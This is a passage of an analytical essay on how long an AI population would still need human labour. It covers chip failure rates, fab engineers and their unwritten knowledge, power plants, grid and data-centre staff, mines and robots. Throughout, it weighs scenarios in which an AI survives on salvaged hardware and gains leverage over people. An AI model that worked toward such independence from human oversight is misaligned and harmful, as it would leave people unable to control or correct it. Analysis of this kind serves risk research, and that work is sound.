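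Many of the remaining faults need only a reset. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Error codes identified ten of these as GPU faults, and Nvidia's standard remedy for each of the five codes involved is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. An AI could do most of that through software.

Only permanent failures shrink the stock. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Byrnes's idea of living on salvage. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model from 2018, entirely from second-hand parts and ran it for a year. It had 58 incidents, and resets or reboots fixed 50 of them. The other eight needed new parts, which they report as a yearly failure rate of 6.25%.

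Of the eight failed parts, one was a GPU, two were network cards and five were ordinary processors (CPUs). The cluster had just 32 CPUs, so about 16% of them failed, compared with under 1% of the GPUs. These are small numbers, and Cao and colleagues had removed weak GPUs beforehand. Still, an AI relying on salvaged hardware might run out of the cheap parts around its GPUs before it ran out of GPUs, unless it could find plenty of those parts too.

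The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs over nearly seven years. The first failure was a lost connection to the server for 1,127 of them and an uncorrectable memory error for 3,093. Together, these make up 22% of the GPUs, or about 3.5% a year if all of them had served the whole time. The true rate of first failures was probably higher, because some GPUs served for less time. However, a GPU may still work after one uncorrectable memory error.

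Cooling seems to have made a large difference. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) finds the highest failure rate in the top cage. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke looked at the bottom cage alone, where more than 95% of GPUs survived for three years. After six years, over 90% of those in the coolest positions were still working, as were over 60% of those in the warmest. The six-year figures imply yearly losses of at most about 2% and 8%, close to the first two rows of the table. The results support Byrnes's point that an AI could make its chips last by looking after them, but also suggest that chips fail faster as they age, which the formula ignores.

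Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. These statements contradict a popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most", which Goedecke traced to an anonymous Google architect quoted by an anonymous investor. Companies do scrap working chips, often because newer ones do more with the same electricity. An AI that couldn't get newer chips would have no reason to do this.

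Some evidence suggests that machines would fail sooner. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5% of hardware failed each month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. The last row of the table uses the low end of that range and assumes no repairs, which is surely too pessimistic for an AI with robots. Newer chips may also be more fragile. *Leto* cites a study in which Nvidia's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, possibly because the H100s have more memory.

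All of these machines also had people looking after them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. Servers were available 99.5% of the time, but many faults needed an engineer, and one memory error went on for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. GPU faults caused none of the eight outages of the whole system. The causes included the network, the file system and a tornado.

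The evidence therefore favours Byrnes on the chips. With good cooling and some repair, a large share of today's chips would probably last more than a decade, though nobody has yet run chips that use this much power for that long. AI Impacts has a stronger case about the grid.

### What is still in dispute

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether the AI would succeed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recommends settling such questions by stating how capable the AI is, how much computing each AI worker needs and what physical equipment it controls, then estimating how long a particular technology would take. It says almost nobody does this and identifies only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar industry that could double in size within weeks. Binder assumes abundant robot labour, which Byrnes's AI would lack.

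Byrnes assumes a genius-level AI and expects it could use a much simpler chip industry than the present one, which people have designed for low cost. One reader of the AI Impacts post thought an AI could probably recover any human skill if it knew the skill had existed and could see and handle things as well as a person. AI Impacts thinks local skill is a more serious obstacle. Nobody can test this yet, but an AI that needed many attempts at each step would use up more of its stock while it learned.

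The starting number of robots matters because robots wear out too. A single accident could destroy a fleet of two. The fleet grows only if each robot helps build more than one replacement before it breaks. A sceptic in another discussion suspected that each generation made from scrap would be clumsier and less reliable than the one before. With thousands of factory-made robots, an AI could withstand many more failures and would have spare parts for years.

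The largest uncertainty may be how much computing power the AI would need. Byrnes supposes that one chip is enough for a human-level AI. Cao and colleagues needed 16 of their old V100s to run a language model with 70 billion parameters, which is far weaker than von Neumann. Their 128-chip cluster produced text at about 4% of the speed of eight new B200s. Byrnes mentions that some people expect each robot to need 10,000 good GPUs to control it. In that case, 10 million chips could run only 1,000 robots at first. After 30 years at the 9% failure rate, about 590,000 chips would still work, enough for 59 robots at 10,000 chips each or 590,000 robots at one chip each.

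## Chip fabrication and the knowledge of its workers

An AI population would need working fabs to replace its chips as they wear out. The fab workers' leverage depends on how long machines remain unable to do their jobs, and on whether anyone else could learn to do them.

### What people do in a fab

A fab builds each chip in layers. As ASML's *Strategic report* explains, machines first cover a silicon wafer with a film of material and then a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and baking and developing fix it in place. Reactive gases then etch away the excess material, and machines also bombard some layers with ions to adjust the silicon's electrical properties. The remaining coating is stripped off before the next layer begins. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

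People hardly touch the wafers. An engineer who develops AI models at a Samsung fab in the United States describes the leading fabs as fully automated except for the maintenance and repair of their equipment. But that work takes many people. ASML, which makes some of the equipment, has around 10,000 of its more than 44,000 employees in customer support, keeping its machines running in other companies' fabs. They work day and night because a stopped machine can cost the fab thousands of euros a minute.

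ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the working day of Edison Alameda, an ASML engineer who looks after extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in Chandler, Arizona. He starts by reading the night team's report on the faults and repairs of the past 12 hours, then works out with other engineers which problems are most urgent. The Arizona Commerce Authority (2025) notes that these engineers need extensive training that continues throughout the job. Because they work for ASML, not the fab's owner, a strike by them could disrupt fabs in several countries at once, even if every fab's own staff turned up for work.

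Installing a new machine also takes skilled people. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tons and costs around $300 million. The Samsung engineer estimates that ASML needs four or five months to assemble one, and that assembly and setup in the fab together take seven to nine months. The machine contains parts from many other firms, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers in total.

Other engineers tune the process to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. This is difficult because the steps affect each other in ways that nobody fully understands. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. In work that needs nanometre accuracy, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can have huge effects, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Software corrects many small errors, but engineers still have to run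 real wafers, study the failures, adjust the settings and try again.

AI has begun to help with some of this. ASML's support engineers use it to diagnose machines and plan maintenance, and the Samsung engineer's job is to build models that improve yields. If AI took over all the diagnosis, fabs would still need people to make the repairs, but these people wouldn't have to be experts, so they would be easier to replace.

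The human work shows no sign of shrinking so far. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales. That revenue grew 26% from the year before, while sales of new machines grew 12%.

### How much AI could speed up chip production

The industry association SEMI projects that capacity for advanced chips will grow by 14% a year. The Samsung engineer estimated that if AI could do all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed, capacity would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two or three years, even with capable humanoid robots as well. After three years, capacity would be 59 to 65% larger than today instead of 48% larger.

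The gain is so small partly because lithography machines are slow to arrive. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine, and an AI that designed better ones wouldn't make ASML's suppliers grind the optics any faster.

Trial runs would also slow AI down. Leading fabs have usually needed one or two years of them to raise their yields, and a single wafer can take months to go through the process. AI could analyse the results almost at once, but it would then have to wait for the next batch. The engineer thinks simulation can't replace the trials, because current physics models miss too much of what happens at this scale.

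Some processes also take a fixed amount of time. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before certain faults appear.

The engineer argues that robots would add little because purpose-built machines already do the repetitive work. A robot that confused two similar seals and installed the wrong one could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them with repairs. Fabs are short of technicians today, but training more people is quicker than building millions of robots.

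The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in this analysis of the bottlenecks but calls the size of the gain a guess. The ends of the range come from multiplying the present growth rate by 1.2 and by 1.3.

ASML counted 48 EUV machines in its sales for 2025, up from 44 in 2024, so the engineer's estimate of about 65 a year is too high. Counting machines understates the growth in printing capacity, because the machines are getting faster. ASML's main EUV model now handles 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the one before it, and the company has upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to that speed.

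ASML is also expanding faster than it used to. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), even this won't fully meet demand, and ASML is looking for ways to expand further.

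Suppose that advanced chip capacity depends only on the number of lithography machines and grows by 14% in 2026. If deliveries of new machines then rise by 30% in each of the next two years, capacity will grow by 16% in 2027 and 18% in 2028. Ordinary commercial expansion could therefore bring growth to the top of the engineer's range without the kind of AI the engineer imagined. This suggests the engineer's estimate is too low, since such an AI would presumably also bring in far more money for new fabs and equipment.

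Still, two successive rises of 30% compound to only 69%. The engineer would accept that the bottleneck was mainly organisational if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML has announced nothing close to that.

AI companies can also get more chips without new fabs by outbidding phone and computer makers for existing capacity. Much of the growth in AI computing has come this way. This growth has to slow once AI uses most of the advanced chips that fabs can make.

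### Slow growth doesn't mean people are needed

The Samsung engineer estimated how quickly output could grow, not how long fabs will need people. Some limits on growth, such as the time concrete takes to set, are the same whether people or robots do the work. People would have no leverage over a chip industry that grew by 14% a year if robots did all the work, but they would have a lot over one that grew by 50% a year and needed a million human technicians.

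Part of the engineer's argument suggests that workers have less leverage than it seems. If robots would add little to output because people only do maintenance and repairs, then a robot would mainly have to learn those tasks to replace them. The tasks are varied and delicate, so this might take a long time. But an owner worried about strikes could have a reason to buy robots even if they didn't raise output.

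Owners could also replace strikers with other people. Entry-level technicians can start after eight to ten weeks of training, while a full qualification takes about two years. A fab could replace its newest technicians within months, but it would have much more trouble replacing the people who know why a particular machine keeps failing.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use in their work but have never written down. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave the example of thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a certain machine from causing a certain problem. He therefore thinks restarting the fabs without their staff could take decades.

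*The Silicon Leash*, an essay by the blogger dnhkng, concludes from similar reasoning that a superintelligent AI would depend on human cooperation for "at least a decade", or 10 to 20 years according to its summary. The main evidence is a comparison between TSMC and Samsung, which buy the same lithography machines and have similar research budgets. TSMC's yields on 5-nanometre chips were 80 to 90% or more, while Samsung struggled to reach 50%. On the next generation, 3-nanometre chips, TSMC was above 90% in 2025 and Samsung was still at about 50%. Samsung has been trying to catch up since 2018 or 2019.

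The comparison is good evidence that a company can own the right machines, employ thousands of highly trained engineers and still lack something important. It isn't a perfect comparison, because Samsung switched to a new type of transistor at 3 nanometres and TSMC did not.

Samsung's lower yield is much weaker evidence that an AI would need TSMC's people to survive. At a yield of 50%, half of Samsung's chips still work, but Samsung has to process 1.8 times as many wafers as TSMC for each good chip. That is a serious problem for a company that competes on price. An AI that only wanted to replace its worn-out chips could tolerate the waste.

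dnhkng also doesn't derive the figure of a decade from anything. The essay cites the 17 years and more than €6 billion ASML spent developing EUV lithography, and the three to five years it takes to build a fab. But ASML had to invent the technology, whereas an AI would start with working machines and their designs.

One of Cotra's two replies to Lee was that AI systems will already have learned the work by the time it matters, because training them on what the Taiwanese workers do is profitable. This also answers dnhkng's argument that nobody can extract tacit knowledge from people who refuse to cooperate, since the training would happen years before any conflict, while the workers were still cooperating as part of their job. Later in the same essay, dnhkng argues that AI could plan a whole economy because the systems at companies like Amazon already "automate tacit knowledge through pattern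 recognition at scale". If AI can already do this in warehouses, it may well become able to do it in fabs.

However, an AI can learn only from what somebody records. The Samsung engineer notes that a fab's sensors often miss the signal that would explain a defect. A technician who hears an odd noise from a pump may have information that no database contains, and the company would have to install a microphone before an AI could learn from the sound.

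Cotra also replied that AI may become so good at learning that it can study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast attributed to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt the similar view that, after AI research is automated and four or five more years' worth of progress has followed, an AI placed at TSMC would learn to do process engineering better than the people there.

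The same delays that limit the growth of output would also slow learning by trial and error. A fab can test many settings side by side, and engineers can check some steps without finishing the wafer. But if a defect shows up only in the finished chip, even a brilliant learner has to wait months to find out whether a fix worked. That wait would be a serious problem for a company in the middle of a strike, but a minor one for an AI with decades' worth of spare chips.

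TSMC's move to Arizona shows how quickly people can pass on this knowledge when they want to. dnhkng reports that the company gave its American engineers 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan. In 2023 TSMC delayed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of people who could install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. By January 2025 it was telling investors that the first Arizona fab was in volume production, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan.

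TSMC took a few years to reproduce its skills on another continent with the help of its own experts, while Samsung has failed to match them in more than six years without that help. Lee's thought experiment is harder than either case because no experienced chipmakers are left anywhere. His estimate of decades may be right for people in that position, but it is weak evidence of how long AI systems would need if they had already worked alongside the experts.

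Fab workers have the most leverage before they have taught anyone else what they know. Andy Grove, a former head of Intel, said in 2010 that America had broken "the chain of experience" by moving manufacturing abroad, as Contrary Research recounts. If AI systems ran the fabs for long enough, people might lose their skills in the same way and need the AI's help to make chips at all, which would give the AI leverage over them.

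### Simpler ways to make chips

In Steven Byrnes's scenario, the scavenging AI's simpler chip industry would use electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern with a beam of electrons instead of projecting it all at once with light. Byrnes says that it can draw finer features than EUV and that the machines are vastly easier to build. They are also extremely slow, so he imagines square-kilometre warehouses with millions of them working in parallel, which no human company would ever pay for.

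A critic with knowledge of the industry agreed that alternatives to EUV exist, but said they were many orders of magnitude slower and thought all of them would need a lot of research to catch up. The critic also explained why an AI couldn't just build a smaller, cheaper EUV machine. The light comes from tin droplets that a laser turns into plasma, and a laser that is too weak produces no plasma and therefore no light.

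Engineers have started to work on the speed problem. Multibeam, which the chip-equipment pioneer David Lam founded in 2010, has built a machine that writes with many electron beams at once, according to SemiWiki's *The Microchip Era Is About to End*.

An AI that only replaced failed chips might need far fewer machines than Byrnes imagines. With 10 million chips, as in the earlier example, it would need 200,000 new ones a year if 2% failed annually. Suppose that a wafer holds 60 large chips, that half of them work, and that 20 layers of each chip need the finest printing. The AI would then have to process about 6,700 wafers a year, printing 133,000 layers. One EUV machine running at full speed could do this in 25 days. If an electron-beam machine were 10,000 times slower, the AI would need about 700 of them working all year, or 3,100 if 9% of its chips failed annually. Memory chips and other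 parts would add to this, but the total would probably still be in the thousands.

By the same arithmetic, an AI might not need a new lithography method for a long time, because it could inherit hundreds of EUV machines and would need only a few. ASML reports that about 95% of the lithography machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. But those machines have had spare parts and skilled engineers, so the AI would have to learn to make the parts and do the repairs. ASML's shortage of new machines limits how fast the chip industry can grow, but an AI trying to survive would have more trouble maintaining the existing ones.

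Electron beams wouldn't remove that problem. ASML's *Field Service Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from the division that makes its electron-beam inspection machines, describes a job diagnosing faults and carrying out regular and irregular maintenance. The wafers would also still need coating, etching and all the other steps, each with its own settings to get right.

Even old and well-understood steps can be hard to do well. The University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains* says that growing silicon crystals for wafers is widely understood, but so sensitive to small details that only a few companies have mastered it. Five of them make the vast majority of the world's supply. Byrnes is probably right that an AI could manage with a much simpler chip industry than ours, but it would still have to learn many such processes through practice.

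## Power, data-centre maintenance and raw materials

Fabs and data centres both stop without electricity. The number of people needed to supply it depends heavily on the kind of power plant.

### Gas, nuclear and solar plants

Jenson, Larsen and colleagues (2024) estimated how many people work on site at typical American power plants in *Quantifying Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Generating Technologies*. A 600-megawatt gas plant has about 25 workers, a 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant has 544, and a 50-megawatt solar farm has 1.2, presumably one technician with occasional help. They found no staffing data for battery sites, though they think somebody probably monitors and repairs them. The table puts their figures on a common scale and adds the people who produce and deliver the fuel.

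| Plant | Staff on site per 100 MW | Fuel workers per 100 MW | Fuel supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 4 | 22 | Continuous, by pipeline |
| Nuclear | 54 | 11 | A new load every 12 to 24 months |
| Solar | 2 | None | None |
| Batteries | No data | None | Charged from other plants |

Solar power takes more staff when it has to run a data centre through the night, because it needs more panels. The off-grid design for southern California mentioned earlier has nearly seven times as many megawatts of panels as its data centre uses. At the staffing rate in the table, a 100-megawatt data centre with the same ratio would need about 16 people to maintain its panels, compared with four at a gas plant. But the gas plant also relies on 22 people at wells and pipelines, or nearly 38 if it ran at full output all year.

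Solar farms would also be much easier for robots to repair than gas turbines. The hot parts of a gas turbine wear out, and every few years a specialist crew has to open the machine and replace them. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels and many identical inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid. If one fails, the rest keep working, so the repair can wait.

Most of the labour in solar power goes into building it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2023) estimates that about 68,000 Americans worked in large-scale solar in 2019, and that only 7% of them worked in operation or maintenance. Machines have started to take over some of the building work. At a Louisiana solar site that will help power Meta's Hyperion data centre, ten autonomous machines drive nearly 1,000 steel piles into the ground each day, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center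 Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. The machines work inside marked-off areas, where little unexpected happens.

Nuclear plants need by far the most staff. The EPA's formula, which includes contractors and staff at head office, is

Staff = 430 + 0.386 × capacity in megawatts

For a 1,000-megawatt plant, the EPA's formula gives 816 people, while the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Measuring Employment Generated by the Nuclear Power Sector* puts the number at about 600. The formula still gives 469 for a 100-megawatt plant, because most of that crew is fixed regardless of the plant's size. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, expects small modular reactors to need about as many workers per megawatt as large ones. To achieve that, their designers will have to eliminate most of the fixed crew.

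Much of this staffing may be due more to rules than to physical work. In *Manning Madness*, Devanney reports that the median American nuclear plant had 241 staff in the late 1970s and 913 in the early 1990s, and blames regulation and industry pressure after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Devanney criticizes these rules, newer plants were also larger, and some of the extra staff surely made the plants safer. Still, an AI that ignored the rules could probably run a reactor with far fewer workers than a utility employs today.

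### Running and repairing the grid

Most data centres get their power through a public grid, which needs its own workers. Software already adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds to keep supply equal to demand, and relays disconnect a damaged line faster than a person could react. Operators in control rooms still plan the day ahead, decide when crews can take equipment out of service, and step in when something unusual happens. Data centres can cause such events. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes how one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that covers 13 American states, and made the lights flicker from Washington to Chicago.

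Control-room work is mostly reading screens and giving instructions, so AI could probably learn most of it fairly soon. Utilities and regulators may take much longer to let AI do it, since a mistake could black out several states.

Nobody has much reason to design a robot to replace large transformers, because the job is rare and each site is a little different. These machines change the voltage of electricity as it moves between power plants, long-distance lines and cities. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build them to order, with backlogs that last years, according to Globaia. A crew has to bring the new transformer in by special truck or rail car, set it on its foundation, attach its connections, fill it with oil and test it.

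Restarting a grid after a total blackout takes both coordination and work on site. Most power plants need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can produce any, so operators begin with the few that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams, and use them to send power to the next plant. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once would bring the grid down again, and then join the separate areas that have power. After Spain and Portugal lost power around midday on 28 April 2025, operators had restored the Spanish transmission grid by about 4 a.m. the next day, with help from France and Morocco. Software could direct this sequence, but someone has to drive to the site if a switch jams or a substation's backup battery runs out.

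### Data centres with their own power plants

Some AI companies plan to avoid the public grid. Oracle (2025) describes two campuses that will burn gas on site, both part of the Stargate project it is building with OpenAI. One is in Shackelford County, Texas, and the other, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, will run independently of the local grid. A third campus, in Abilene, Texas, draws on the public grid and will eventually use its gas turbines only for backup.

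A strike by grid workers wouldn't cut the power at Doña Ana. Its owners would depend instead on the people who produce the gas, maintain the pipelines and service the turbines. By Jenson and colleagues' figures, 84% of the people behind a gas plant's output work on the fuel and 16% at the plant. On-site gas therefore changes which workers could stop a data centre but does much less to reduce their number. That number may fall anyway, since American gas production rose by 10% in 2019 while employment in it rose by only 2%, according to EPA.

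On-site solar panels and batteries would also remove the need for fuel workers, but they take up a lot of land. A one-gigawatt campus built like the Californian design would need almost 7,000 megawatts of panels. At roughly five acres per megawatt, they would cover about 34,000 acres, or 24 times the area of the Doña Ana site. The panels would also have to be manufactured, and the United States imported about 88% of its panels in 2022.

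Private power plants don't free AI from the grid entirely, because fabs, wafer makers and most mines still use public electricity. Private plants also take time to build. 404 Media points out that a good builder can finish a data centre in under a year, but new power generation for it could take a decade.

A solar farm with batteries will probably be the first of these power sources able to run without people. That seems plausible in ten years if robots learn to replace panels, inverters and battery modules outdoors. A gas plant might be able to run without its small crew about as soon, but the wells and pipelines that supply it would probably need people for longer. Public grids will probably need line and transformer crews for at least fifteen years, and nuclear plants may keep their staff for decades for legal reasons alone. The order is more certain than the dates, which depend on robots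 that don't yet exist.

### Who works in a data centre

Estimates of how many people a large data centre needs can differ by a factor of 30 for the same place. The business news site Quartz (2026) reports that the developer in Abilene has to employ only 57 people permanently, while Oracle expects nearly 1,700 jobs at the campus and a planned expansion nearby. Neither number is a good measure of how many workers the site needs, because the 57 is a legal minimum that the developer accepted in return for lower taxes, and Oracle's number comes from a fact sheet promoting the project.

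Other figures mostly fall in between. Meta expects to keep about 500 permanent workers at its site in Louisiana, and Microsoft up to 600 at one in Indiana. Smaller sites need fewer. Fortune (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate of under 200 local jobs at a typical data centre, and Gizmodo reports that Microsoft employs 325 people across all its data centres in Texas. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, reports that Oracle usually has more than a thousand workers per site, but this includes security guards and staff who receive shipments and order parts.

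Even the high figures are small compared with the tens of millions of people who Cotra guesses sustain today's AI. If every gigawatt of AI data centres needed 1,700 people, 30 gigawatts would need about 50,000. A walkout by that many people could do a lot of damage, but a company would have relatively few workers to replace.

Data-centre staff wouldn't be easy to replace at the moment. In a 2024 Uptime Institute survey cited by Quartz, 51% of data-centre operators said they had trouble finding qualified candidates. The staff work around the clock. Some look after the building by servicing generators, replacing backup batteries, fixing pumps and fans, and finding leaks in the pipes that carry coolant to the chips. Others look after the computers by swapping failed parts, restarting frozen servers, and replacing cables. A common repair is to pull out a component and push it back in, which technicians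 call reseating. They also clean the ends of optical fibres, because a speck of dust can block the light that carries the data.

### Robots among the servers

Data centres use robots mainly to move and count things. Beyondsoft's *How We Help a Hyperscaler Improve Data Center Operations with Robotic Automation* describes a nationwide deployment for one large American cloud company. More than 90 robots tow heavy loads and more than 30 scan inventory, but only about ten help with repairs and deliver parts. People support the robots day and night. Beyondsoft sells this service, so it has little reason to understate what the robots can do.

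Other robots patrol data centres. Boston Dynamics told Business Insider that data centres' interest in its four-legged robot had risen sharply over the past year, Fortune (2026) reports. These robots film the site and alert the authorities to intruders, but people still have to deal with the intruders.

Meta is testing robots on actual repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), drawing on reporting by WIRED, says that a pair of two-armed robots has been practising cable work in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Another robot arm restarts servers, and machines at a site in Ohio reseat components. One worker estimated that a robot that could swap cables reliably might eliminate up to 80% of the work in some roles.

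After more than a year, though, the Altoona robots were still slower than people and worked under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines AI companies most want. Some of its older inventory robots have greyscale cameras, so they can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

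Microsoft Research has built robots that clean and install optical fibres and handle the small modules that turn electrical signals into light. In *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues describe the wider plan, in which the software that runs the network also directs the robots and can send one to fix a part before it fails. They set out four stages of automation, similar to those used for self-driving cars, and think a fully self-maintaining data centre is "many years away".

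Companies could make this much easier by designing the building for the robots. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a data centre in space, where sending a technician would be extremely expensive. Its processors and storage come in cartridges, which a simple machine swaps like a tool changer in a factory. Fixed robot arms handle the power and cooling parts. At least two arms can reach each critical part, unless a second arm can rescue the one that does. The design has no humanoid robots. Nobody has built this data centre, but its cartridges and fixed arms would presumably work on the ground too.

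Within five years, robots could well be doing most of the routine server work in purpose-built data centres, since the tasks are repetitive and several large companies are funding the research. Burst pipes, damaged generators and electrical faults are harder to deal with, and the trials at Meta and Microsoft don't include them. A large site that needs nobody for years at a time seems unlikely within about ten years. It could happen sooner if owners start designing whole buildings around robots, though existing buildings would probably lag well behind new ones.

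### Driverless mines and a small town's quartz

Mining companies have automated much of the driving at their largest mines. Rio Tinto began using driverless trucks at its iron mines in Western Australia in 2008, and its first driverless train delivered ore to port in 2018. Staff supervise both from Perth, around 1,500 kilometres away. The trucks repeat the same mapped routes in areas where few people go, and a single mine moves so much rock that small savings per load pay for the system.

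Many people still work at these mines. Mechanics service the trucks and replace their tyres, crews load explosives into drill holes, and someone has to clear the crusher when a boulder jams it.

High-purity quartz is a much smaller business. Chipmakers' suppliers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and impurities in the crucible would spoil the silicon, so they rely on the unusually pure deposits around Spruce Pine. Workers there dig out the rock, crush it, and use chemicals to separate and clean the quartz. When Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, production stopped, and Sibelco, the larger of the two producers, took about two weeks to begin restarting. Other people first had to repair the roads and power lines, so driverless trucks at the quarry would not have restarted production any sooner.

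Automating a quarry of this size would also bring less profit than automating an iron mine. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier raised this as a general problem, suggesting that companies have a strong incentive to automate chip factories but perhaps a much weaker one to automate the many suppliers further up the chain. Cotra's answer was the general-purpose robot, which would spare companies from developing a special machine for each small quarry.

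The industry may also depend less on Spruce Pine quartz than its market share suggests. Other deposits exist and manufacturers can make synthetic quartz, though both would cost more or take time to expand. An AI replacing only its failed chips would need very little quartz anyway.

Getting materials from the mine to the factory involves many more people. Large cargo ships usually sail with a crew of about twenty. Ports have automated some cranes, but at most ports dockworkers still fasten and release containers by hand. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, but Lee expects it to take the company years to expand to most taxi services, because it has to build the cars and win approval from regulators. A self-driving truck may still need a person to unload it.

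### The last one per cent of the work

Lee thinks large numbers of people will still be needed to do the part of each job that robots can't finish. His examples include logging, climbing telephone poles, and moving through crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cables. These jobs are spread over so many places that no single community could supply all the workers.

The number of workers AI still needs depends heavily on where the remaining work is. Suppose AI depends on 100,000 workplaces with 20 people each, and robots take over 99% of the work. The remaining work would fill only 20,000 full-time jobs. But if urgent faults could happen at any hour, each site would need someone on hand day and night. That takes about five employees per site, or 500,000 in total. If a crew of five could cover ten neighbouring sites, 50,000 would be enough.

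The number of people needed for repairs depends on how long a repair can wait and how far away the next site is. Solar farms already operate with roughly one person per 50 megawatts because most of their faults aren't urgent. A blocked crusher at a remote mine is more urgent if the smelter has little ore in stock, but the company could keep a larger stock.

Lee's examples also come from an economy that serves people. Most of the cables in crawl spaces run to homes and offices, and an AI population that only had to sustain itself could ignore them. It would still need long-distance cables, power lines and a great many suppliers. Globaia maps 394 sites in the AI supply chain, and each buys pumps, lubricants and spare parts from companies that aren't on the map. Lee is probably right that thousands of people with today's robots would be too few to do all this work, but his guess that it would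 take tens of millions seems high for AI's own needs.

On present evidence, mines and transport will need people on site for at least another fifteen years, even if fewer of them drive vehicles. This is the least certain estimate here. Driverless trucks took many years to spread through even the richest mines, which supports Lee's view. But those trucks could do only one job, and a cheap robot that could do most jobs would spread very differently.

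## Robots: skill, reliability and numbers

Fabs, mines, substations and data centres still need people for repairs and odd jobs that are too varied for a special machine to do each one. A general-purpose robot could do many of them. If such robots worked well, fab technicians, line crews, data-centre staff and miners might all lose their leverage within a few years of each other.

The robots would need to be skilled enough for the work and run for a long time without repairs, and factories would have to make millions of them.

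### Control or bodies

Humanoid robots can already walk, see and pick things up, yet they do little useful work, and Cotra and Lee disagreed about why. Cotra thinks the robots' "bad brains" probably hold them back more than their bodies do, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, progress could be sudden, because a company can send better software to every robot it has already sold. Better hands would spread much more slowly, since someone has to design, manufacture and fit them.

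Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, takes Cotra's side in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Machine bodies have therefore been good enough for skilled work for decades, with a person in control. Such machines stayed rare because they still needed an operator, so they made sense only where nobody could go in person. Binder adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

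Both examples are a little weaker than they sound. Remote work can be slow and expensive and still be worthwhile when the alternative is sending someone into a radioactive room, and most people with a hook still have one ordinary hand. But the examples suggest that a lot of skilled work doesn't require anything close to a human hand.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and human hands are full of touch sensors that help with this.

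Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory and warehouse robots, makes the case in more detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes a Swedish laboratory's video of a woman who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After the researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

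Brooks thinks robots also lack the data to learn this skill. AI learned to handle speech, images and text from recordings people had made for other purposes, using technology that already preserved what a human listener or viewer needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Tesla and Figure, two American makers of humanoids, have said they will train their robots on video of people working, but video doesn't show how hard a finger presses.

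In September 2025, Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's current company makes warehouse robots on wheels.

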